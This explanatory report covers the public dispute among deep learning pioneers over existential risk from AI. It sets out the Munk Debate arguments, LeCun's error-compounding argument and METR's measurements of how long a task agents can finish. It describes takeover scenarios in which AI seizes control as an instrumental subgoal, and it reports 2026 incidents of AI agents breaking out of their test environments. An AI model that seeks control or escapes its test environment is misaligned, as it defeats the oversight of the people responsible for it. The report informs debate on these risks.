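# The public split among deep learning pioneers over existential risk from AI

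## Who disagrees, and how the dispute became public

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in their field, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. Since 2023 they have disagreed in public about whether AI could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Hinton and Bengio think it could, and that governments should act now. LeCun thinks the fear is unfounded and that voicing it does harm.

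### Three careers and one award

Deep learning is a way of training neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple calculations. "Deep" means that the network has many layers. The calculations depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes these numbers a little at a time until the outputs are right. In the 1980s Hinton helped show how this training could work across several layers. LeCun built networks that processed images, and Bengio worked on language, including early networks that predicted the next word of a text.

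The careers of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun overlapped for decades. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked at Bell Labs with Bengio in the early 1990s, and all three took part in a programme of the Canadian research funder CIFAR, according to GeekWire's report on their Turing Award. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the award, announced it on 27 March 2019. Hinton was then dividing his time between Google, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, while Bengio was a professor in Montreal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute (ACM, 2019). LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019).

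All three have changed posts since then. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit he leads that works on safe designs for AI, and Hugo Larochelle replaced him as scientific director of Mila. Hinton left Google in 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. According to Fortune (2026), both men warned that their discoveries carried profound risks. LeCun left Meta and now chairs a start-up called AMI Labs. He explained the move at a conference in July 2026, where he described the language models behind today's chatbots as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

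Other Turing Award winners do not all fit into the same two camps. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Andrew Yao, who won in 2000, joined Bengio, Hinton and others in warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 award with Richard Sutton, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is bad engineering practice, a criticism that implies no view about extinction. Sutton argued in his talk *AI Succession* (2023) that machines will inevitably succeed humans and that people should not resist it. He therefore accepts much of what Hinton and Bengio predict but does not regard it as a disaster.

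Andrew Ng, who has never won the award, is a prominent supporter of LeCun's side in the dispute. He co-founded Google's deep learning research team. In *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, from September 2026, CBS News asked him, as its expert, whether people should take the warnings seriously.

### The terms of the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The second part matters because several of the disputed scenarios leave people alive but no longer in charge. In this report, "the concerned" are Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers who hold that AI poses a serious existential risk, and "the sceptics" are LeCun and other leading researchers who hold that this risk is negligible, far off or easily engineered away.

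Much of the quarrel is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs are usually autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it.

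Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term LeCun rejects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. LeCun thinks either will require world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of an action. A robot with a good world model could predict that a glass will fall if pushed off a table, without having to try it first.

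An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize or minimize. A misspecified objective, followed to the letter, rewards something its designers did not want. Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which could do so by getting rid of people. A guardrail, in LeCun's usage, is a term in the objective that penalizes harmful plans.

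An instrumental subgoal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, is one that a system pursues because it helps with almost any goal. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

### How the disagreement came into the open in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio signed the letter, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. In an online conversation in early April, LeCun and Ng argued against the proposed pause.

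Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Two days later, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". Fortune (2023) reported that he had left to speak more freely and had recently changed his mind about how well these systems could reason. By his own count, he then received a request to talk every two minutes. He agreed to advise the White House, Elon Musk and Senator Bernie Sanders, among others, according to Fortune (2023).

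In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, LeCun called Hinton an old friend who had gone through "some sort of epiphany". He said Hinton had once expected human-level intelligence in 50 or 100 years, but now thought it was perhaps 20 years away. LeCun objected to the idea that an intelligent system will necessarily dominate, but not to the shorter estimate.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the first to sign. LeCun did not sign. The statement gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people with quite different worries could easily agree to it. It shows only that the signatories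 thought the risk worth a government's attention.

The pioneers' friendships survived the dispute. In the autumn, LeCun posted a photograph to make the point that friends can disagree, around the time he and Bengio were arguing on Facebook about the release of powerful models.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The two sides debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023, before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark, a professor at MIT, argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

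Rudyard Griffiths, who hosts the debates, interviewed the speakers beforehand for The Hub. LeCun told him that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", like making a jet engine safe. He said people find the solution hard to imagine because nobody has yet invented the kind of system that could reach human level, and he compared asking for safe AI now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He also said that human-level AI will not simply emerge one day, and that engineers will have to build it gradually, starting with systems much less intelligent than people that they can run in a closed environment and switch off.

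LeCun gave three further replies. First, he said the wish to dominate evolved in social species with a hierarchy, such as baboons and humans. Orangutans lack it, and he argued that machines will too unless someone builds it in. Second, he said people with bad intentions will have powerful AI, but people with good intentions are more numerous and better funded and will have more powerful AI. Third, he argued that if AI cannot be made safe, nobody will build it, just as engineers gave up the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s.

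He also admitted that autoregressive LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if someone scaled them up to human level. He did not expect that to happen, and bet that such models would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that can reason and plan and are easier to control. Asked whether any opposing argument kept him awake, he said that he had thought a good deal about safe design and had a possible solution, though "we don't know if it works", since no one had built it. A few sentences later he concluded: "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested design is a reason for hope, but a weak basis for not worrying at all.

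Tegmark described three routes to disaster. In the first, an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match human goals, and people suffer the same fate as species whose forest humans cleared for money. In the second, a person who wants to kill as many people as possible obtains an obedient superintelligence. In the third, which he thought the most obvious and the least discussed, companies that keep human workers and managers lose to companies that replace them with AI, armies with human generals lose to armies without them, and people end up neither needed nor in control. This route requires neither a disobedient AI nor a person intent on murder. LeCun's points about evolution and well-equipped defenders address the first two routes but not the third.

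Tegmark also doubted that society would stop developing the technology if it looked dangerous. He said that cautious thinkers had for years advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet and against teaching them to write code or manipulate people. By then, developers had done all three under commercial pressure.

Before the speeches, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Some accounts report a four-point shift in the closing vote, but the organiser's own results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, gives a swing of three points away from the motion. LeCun and Mitchell won because the debate is awarded to the side that gains support. The swing implies a final vote of 64 to 36, so nearly two thirds of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat.

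The net shift of three points does not show that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, as The Hub claimed in a headline (listed in Munk Debates, 2023), because larger shifts in both directions could have partly cancelled out. The voting system also failed at the end of the evening and people had to vote by email, so the two polls may have counted somewhat different groups. Still, 92 percent had said at the start that they were open to changing their minds, and by the organiser's figures neither side moved many of them.

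Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who supported the motion, soon offered the explanation that the speakers had often answered different questions, and he found five places where they had done so.

1. LeCun said that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark said that people had to admit the risk in order to solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. An outside observer can say that fires seldom spread, while the fire chief, whose work is the reason they seldom spread, has to treat the danger as extremely serious.
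2. All four drifted into arguing about how soon dangerous AI would come and whether LLMs would lead to it. The motion specified neither a date nor a technique. If astronomers found a meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat.
3. Both sides chose arguments partly for the mood that they conveyed, which may win debates but does little to find out what is true.
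4. Speakers slid from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Someone can believe in a large risk and still oppose a particular ban, as Byrnes himself did.
5. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this takes for granted that the risk is small, which was the matter under debate.

The confusion over dates and techniques was the most damaging, because it hid a disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell, who argued on the same side. On Byrnes's reading, Bengio and Tegmark thought that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, largely because of LLMs. LeCun also allowed that human-level AI might come in 5 to 20 years, but from research like his own. Mitchell expected LeCun's programme to fail too, and saw no dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. LeCun was therefore closer to his opponents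 on timing but closer to Mitchell on the merits of LLMs. Byrnes himself doubted that LLMs would reach human level but still feared AI, and he criticised Bengio for nearly conceding that the worry depends on a short timetable.

Byrnes then identified what he saw as his main disagreement with each opponent. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient, but Byrnes thought the same design would produce machines that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He disagreed with Mitchell about how confident anyone can be about timing. He argued that thirty years is a long time in AI research, and that nobody can justify being 99 percent sure that a given advance is more than thirty years away, or that it is less.

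### Where the three stand in late 2026

None of the three has changed sides. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase describes his view of a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. He blames those incidents on poor design and oversight. He also called it "incredibly destructive" for the heads of AI companies to tell the public that AI could kill everyone.

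He repeated his main point to reporters in Seoul on 12 October, saying that an AI takeover is science fiction and that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that current AI, except in mathematics and software, only repeats knowledge that people have already gathered, and that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further on selected examples) so that they do not give dangerous answers. The claim about fine-tuning seems to conflict with his 2023 remark that such models are intrinsically unsafe, but the two are consistent if he means that fine-tuning is enough for models too weak to do great harm. His bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear runs until June 2028, and as of December 2026 they are still the leading systems.

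Hinton has taken his case to legislatures. He testified to a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026 (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026), and on 16 September he spoke to US senators at a private briefing. Bernie Sanders had called the briefing to discuss what he described as "extraordinary dangers", as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated one of the agent incidents, were due to address members of both parties for an hour. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

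Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants independent evaluators to test models, much as regulators test medicines, and said the senators had responded well to this comparison. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) also reports his answer to the carbon dioxide example. A moderately intelligent system might get rid of people, Hinton said, while a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. More intelligence could therefore make people safer, if the machine's main concern were human well-being. At present, he said, its main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and a much smarter machine would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

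Bengio used similar language in the same weeks. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and that the world needs controls on it like those on nuclear arms, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported. On 24 November CBS News published an interview with him, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, which introduced him as the most cited living scientist and described him as worried that society is not ready for what is coming.

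### The two arguments, step by step

Laid out as premises, the case of the concerned runs like this.

1. AI that matches and then far exceeds people is likely within years or a few decades, and LLMs may well lead to it. The case for urgency weakens if a language model's errors compound until it fails, or if a model that learns from text cannot learn how the world works.
2. Nobody yet knows how to give such a machine an objective that reliably captures what people want. Here the question is whether engineers can build safe objectives into a machine, as LeCun says they can.
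3. A capable machine with almost any objective will arrive at instrumental subgoals, including control over its surroundings, without anyone telling it to. Hinton's warning rests chiefly on this step.
4. A machine much more capable than people could get its way against human resistance. The agent incidents of 2026 are early and partial evidence on this and on the pursuit of subgoals, and the two sides read them in opposite ways.
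5. Careful developers cannot protect everyone, because competitors will cut corners and some people will misuse what they obtain. The release of models with open weights is the sharpest practical case, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.
6. The risk of extinction or permanent loss of control is therefore large enough to act on now.

Tegmark's scenario of gradual replacement rests on fewer assumptions. It requires very capable machines and strong competition, and it could happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

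The sceptics reach the same conclusion for largely different reasons. Mitchell is calm because she thinks human-level AI is a long way off. LeCun's argument is more detailed, and it has to hold even if human-level AI comes soon.

1. LLMs will not reach human level, because their errors compound and because text leaves out most of how the physical world works.
2. Human-level AI will need a new design with a world model. Engineers will build it gradually, and will be able to test and correct it while it is still weaker than they are.
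3. They can give this design safe objectives, with guardrails that keep it under human direction.
4. It will have no drive to dominate, because intelligence does not bring one, and so it will not seek control unless someone builds it to.
5. People with good intentions will have more and better AI than people with bad ones. LeCun takes this as a reason to publish powerful models openly, where the concerned see a reason for restraint.
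6. The existential risk is therefore negligible, and if a safe design turns out to be impossible, people will not build the machine.

The burden of proof is uneven. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five premises of the concerned has a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. A sceptic could fairly call that unlikely. Yet most people would not accept an 8 percent chance of extinction, so the concerned can be unsure of every premise and still have a case. A sceptic who calls the risk negligible has to be nearly certain that at least one premise is false. Few outsiders can judge the premises, which is why so much of the public argument has turned to the speakers' standing, employers and interests.

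LeCun's argument depends most on its opening claim that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence. If they do, the safer design he has in mind will come too late to help, and the machines in use will be the kind he called intrinsically unsafe in 2023.

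## Whether a language model's errors compound until it fails

LeCun's best-known reason for expecting LLMs to fall short of human level is a short calculation meant to show that their errors compound until they fail. He has presented it since 2023, when he bet in The Hub that such models would disappear. In September 2025 he repeated at New York University that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. If the calculation describes real models, no LLM can complete long tasks, and the scenarios that worry Hinton and Bengio would require a different kind of AI.

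### The calculation

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, drew a tree of all the token sequences that a model could write, with the correct answers as one small part of it. Each new token is a fork in the tree. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer out of the correct part. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens (about 75 words) is correct about 37 percent of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004 percent of the time, or one time in 23,000. LeCun concludes on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

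Better training lowers e, but by this formula it only postpones the failure. With e = 0.001, the probability of a correct answer falls to 37 percent at 1,000 tokens instead of 100, and to 0.0045 percent at 10,000. In social media posts transcribed on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He wrote that a real solution would have to make LLMs non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023) records the same argument from May of that year.

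The arithmetic is right. Whether it describes a working LLM depends on what it assumes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one. A fourth is that every token is decisive, so that any slip spoils the whole answer. LeCun knows that the argument leans on them. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

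### What happens without each assumption

Most tokens can vary without making an answer wrong, as when a model writes "big" for "large". Others are decisive, and writing "increase" for "decrease" can make the whole answer wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to LeCun's formula. It cites earlier studies in which only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depended on distant context, and gives these "key" tokens their own error rate. Suppose that 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, that the model gets each wrong 1 percent of the time, and that it never makes a serious mistake on the rest. The answer is then correct about 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.004 percent if the same error rate applied to all 1,000 tokens and any error made the answer wrong.

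That is a large gain, but if key tokens remain 9 percent of the text, it only delays the decline. At 10,000 tokens the same model is correct about 0.01 percent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore need the stronger claim that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text or stops growing altogether. If it stops growing, reliability stops falling too. They argue that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for an essay but less so for a large program, where each new component requires new decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one test.

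The error rate also need not stay constant, and the evidence on this point partly favours LeCun. A model reads its own earlier output, so an early mistake becomes part of what it works from later. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this roughly, with earlier failures raising the chance of failure at each later step. If they raise it by 2 percent per step, the failure rate after 100 steps is about seven times the initial rate. The paper does not fit that number to data. However, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped sharply, typically at lengths between 10 and 300, although the models could take in far more text. On such tasks, (1 − e)^n overestimates accuracy.

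Independence matters because errors that cluster in some tasks cause fewer tasks to fail than independent errors at the same average rate. Suppose a model makes no serious errors on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 0.02 per token on the other half. Its average rate is still 0.01, but it succeeds on about half of its 1,000-token tasks.

Recovery changes the picture most. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that a model on the wrong track returns with probability r. In the long run departures and returns balance. If p is the share of time on track, then e × p = r × (1 − p), which gives

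p = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, p is about 95 percent and stays there no matter how long the task runs. Miranda proposes a model of this kind as an alternative to LeCun's and suggests testing which better fits success rates at different task lengths, but gives no data.

A model cannot recover from some errors. An agent may delete the only copy of a file, or rely on a false premise that nothing later exposes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats an early error as one that a model cannot roll back by itself, and proposes a training method to deal with it. If one error in a hundred is fatal and the model recovers from the others, LeCun's formula still applies, with an e of about 0.0001. The model's chance of avoiding a fatal error then falls a hundred times more slowly, to about 90 percent after 1,000 steps and about 37 percent after 10,000.

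### Checkers and repeated attempts

A model can also retry a task. If each attempt succeeds 37 percent of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.63 to the tenth power, or about 1 percent. A checker that reliably picks out a correct answer therefore raises the success rate from 37 to about 99 percent.

Starting again from the beginning does little for a long answer, since a model that succeeds once in 23,000 attempts would need about 23,000 of them. Checking the work in pieces takes far fewer tokens. If the model writes the 1,000-token answer in ten pieces of 100 tokens, with a check on each piece and up to ten attempts at it, each piece succeeds about 99 percent of the time and the whole answer about 90 percent. A piece takes fewer than three attempts on average, so the model writes under 3,000 tokens in all, compared with about 23 million if it restarts from the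 beginning after each failure.

These calculations hold only if the attempts differ from one another and the checker works. A model that lacks a necessary fact will fail every time. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly argue that taking a majority vote among several answers helps with reasoning errors but not with gaps in knowledge. A weak checker does the most harm on hard problems. If it accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, about 92 percent of the accepted answers are correct when the model is right 37 percent of the time, but fewer than one in a thousand are correct when the model is right 0.004 percent of the time.

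Developers have changed all of these quantities since 2023. They train models to write out long working before answering. Only the final answer counts, so the model can correct mistakes in its working, which raises r. Running a calculator or a program lowers e on steps the model would otherwise do without tools. Software tests reveal a failure soon after the model causes it, which also raises r and makes further attempts worthwhile.

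Proofs suit this way of working especially well. In a proof language such as Lean, a program checks every step and rejects invalid ones. A model can fail thousands of times without weakening the proof that finally passes, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Developers can also use the checker's result as a reward in training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check solutions in both, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This helps explain why some of the most striking AI results of 2026 were in mathematics. LeCun's 2024 slides had listed mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things that autoregressive LLMs are not good for.

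He could reply that a model with tools, a checker and repeated attempts is the "major redesign" he allowed for on his slide. The whole system does more than write one token after another, but the model inside it is still autoregressive, and he had said in his posts that the solution was to stop building models that way. Miranda's description of the choice, as one between models with and without a checker, seems better. A developer can add a checker without abandoning autoregressive models.

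### Experiments on errors in long tasks

The early experiments supported LeCun. His slide cites *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on the limits of LLMs in multi-step tasks. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) credits it with a more formal proof of LeCun's argument and adds an experiment. Two LLMs often got the last digit of an arithmetic answer wrong when they had to write out the whole number, but became more accurate and more confident when they were given the correct earlier digits. The models could work out the digit, but their own earlier output interfered. The paper suggests that a model may detect that its output has gone wrong and then keep making errors, as if the task were to continue a wrong answer.

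*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models more directly on increasingly long tasks. It gave them the necessary knowledge and a plan, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their error rate per step rose when they could see their earlier mistakes, as the pessimists feared. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it and let them complete much longer tasks in a single turn. That improvement came from changing how people train and run the model, without a new architecture.

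Sinha and colleagues also used LeCun's kind of arithmetic to reach an optimistic conclusion. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9 percent it can complete about 690, and at 99.99 percent about 6,900. Progress on short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish grows tenfold. The formula limits that length only if the error rate e stops falling, and LeCun's argument gives no reason why it should stop at any particular value.

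### How long a task agents can finish

The non-profit METR, which tests AI systems, measures this length in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes the method. METR times skilled people on each task, runs agents (models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal) on the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's "50 percent time horizon" is the human time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the agent takes, which is often several times shorter.

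Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. An agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that the task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the agent succeeds on a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), and doubling the length squares the chance of success. To find the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, set 0.5^(t/T) = 0.8. Then

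t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. METR had measured them at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged within the margin of error. He took the fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that agents of that time were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20 percent.

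Newer agents fitted the rule less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.18. Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis in which the failure rate falls as the task proceeds, for every model tested. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing would then be less likely to fail in the second hour.

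But averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on hard tasks and 100 minutes on easy ones, in equal numbers. It succeeds on about 25 percent of tasks that take 100 minutes. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6 percent at 200 minutes. The agent instead succeeds on about 12.5 percent, because nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks, although its failure rate has not fallen within any task. Real agents do show such a divide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

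Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves alone cannot separate the two explanations, and tried to separate them using repeated runs of the same tasks. For five frontier models in METR's older data, the results suggest that the failure rate rises on average during a task, rather than staying level or falling, which would be worse than LeCun assumed. In METR's newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. The method also rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and Zhao allows that human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty. Nobody has yet shown whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

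Language models can clearly work for much longer than before. In March 2026 Cotra (2026), who then worked at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. METR's best figure in early 2025 had been 59 minutes. The new estimate was rough, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough for the model to fail. In January Cotra had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that forecast seemed to her much too low. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working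 week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact lengths are less reliable than the trend. METR had to estimate how long most of the new long tasks take because people have not completed them under timed conditions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so growth over that range was easier than it looked. Difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes, where all the recent growth has occurred.

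Agents do much worse where nobody can check the work automatically. In METR's update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal also reports estimates by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimates that the 80 percent horizon in everyday use was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, less than a thirtieth of what METR's chart would suggest. These are one investor's adjusted figures, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if agents fail sooner when fewer of their errors are caught.

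### What is left of the argument

Agents are still less reliable on longer tasks, so one that must be right nearly every time can be trusted only with much shorter tasks. The table shows how long a task an agent can do at higher success rates if it succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks. One column assumes Ord's constant failure rate. The other assumes that the rate falls during the task, as in the analysis that changed his mind, and uses a typical value for how quickly it falls for AI agents.

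| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 percent | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90 percent | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99 percent | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Ord calls the 99 percent horizons deeply uncertain because the data don't show which curve is right at the extremes. On either curve, an agent that can sometimes do a week's work is far from reliable enough for a company to let it do that work unsupervised.

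The claim that the problem is unfixable has held up much worse. An agent that does a week's work writes far more than 1,000 tokens. If it wrote 100,000 and succeeded half the time, its rate of fatal errors would be about 7 in a million tokens. Autoregressive models have improved by this measure for years, and the measurements show no ceiling. LeCun may still be right that LLMs will stop short of human level, but he needs a reason other than compounding errors.

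LeCun's slide also used the formula to argue that LLMs are "not controllable", and that argument holds up better. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that passes, but if an agent with access to a bank account or a power grid does something irreversible, its user can't discard that run. More steps mean more chances for this to happen. This is a reason to worry about capable LLMs, so it supports Hinton and Bengio at least as much as it supports LeCun.

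## Whether a model trained on text can learn how the world works

LeCun's other main argument against LLMs is that text describes only a small part of physical reality, so a model trained on it can write fluently about the world while understanding it superficially. This argument would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Mitchell made a similar argument to The Hub in 2023. People have bodies, she said, and from infancy they act on the world to see how it works. Much of what they learn that way never reaches Wikipedia or the other sites that developers use for training, so she doubted that a language model could have the same kind of knowledge.

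If the skeptics are right, LLMs will stall well short of human level no matter how much developers spend on them, and people worried about existential risk have more time than they fear.

### Checking LeCun's sums

In his April 2023 conversation with Ng, LeCun said that developers trained LLMs on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. His estimate is about right for someone reading 250 words a minute, who would need about 22,800 years.

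He meant that people plainly do not become intelligent this way. Frank (2023) estimated how many words people encounter. A child who grows up with little language may hear about 6 million by the age of five, and a literate 20-year-old has encountered perhaps 400 million. LeCun now assumes that an LLM is trained on 20 trillion words, 50,000 times as many as the 20-year-old has encountered. Yet a child who has heard few words can learn the rules of a new board game, while a model trained on so little text produces incoherent sentences.

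By 2024 LeCun was arguing that vision makes up the difference. LeCun's Harvard slides assume that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and that about 2 million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain. If each fibre carries b bytes a second, the child has received

57.6 million × 2 million × b ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 × b bytes

LeCun set b at 10 in 2024, then at 1 in September 2025 in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, his slides for a seminar at New York University (LeCun, 2025). By then he had also raised his estimate of the text. The table's first two rows recompute his comparisons, and the last two mix the old and new figures.

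| Figures used | Text (bytes) | b | Child's visual data (bytes) | Child's data ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2 × 10^13 | 10 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 58 |
| September 2025 | 9 × 10^13 | 1 | 1.15 × 10^14 | 1.3 |
| Old text, new b | 2 × 10^13 | 1 | 1.15 × 10^14 | 5.8 |
| New text, old b | 9 × 10^13 | 10 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 13 |

LeCun gave the 2024 ratio as 50, which is close enough. His reading times are also right, except in the 2025 slides, which give 450,000 years for reading the text at 12 hours a day. The correct figure is about 304,000 years, and 450,000 fits the eight-hour day he had used before. LeCun (2026) corrected this to 400,000 years at nine hours a day in *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University.

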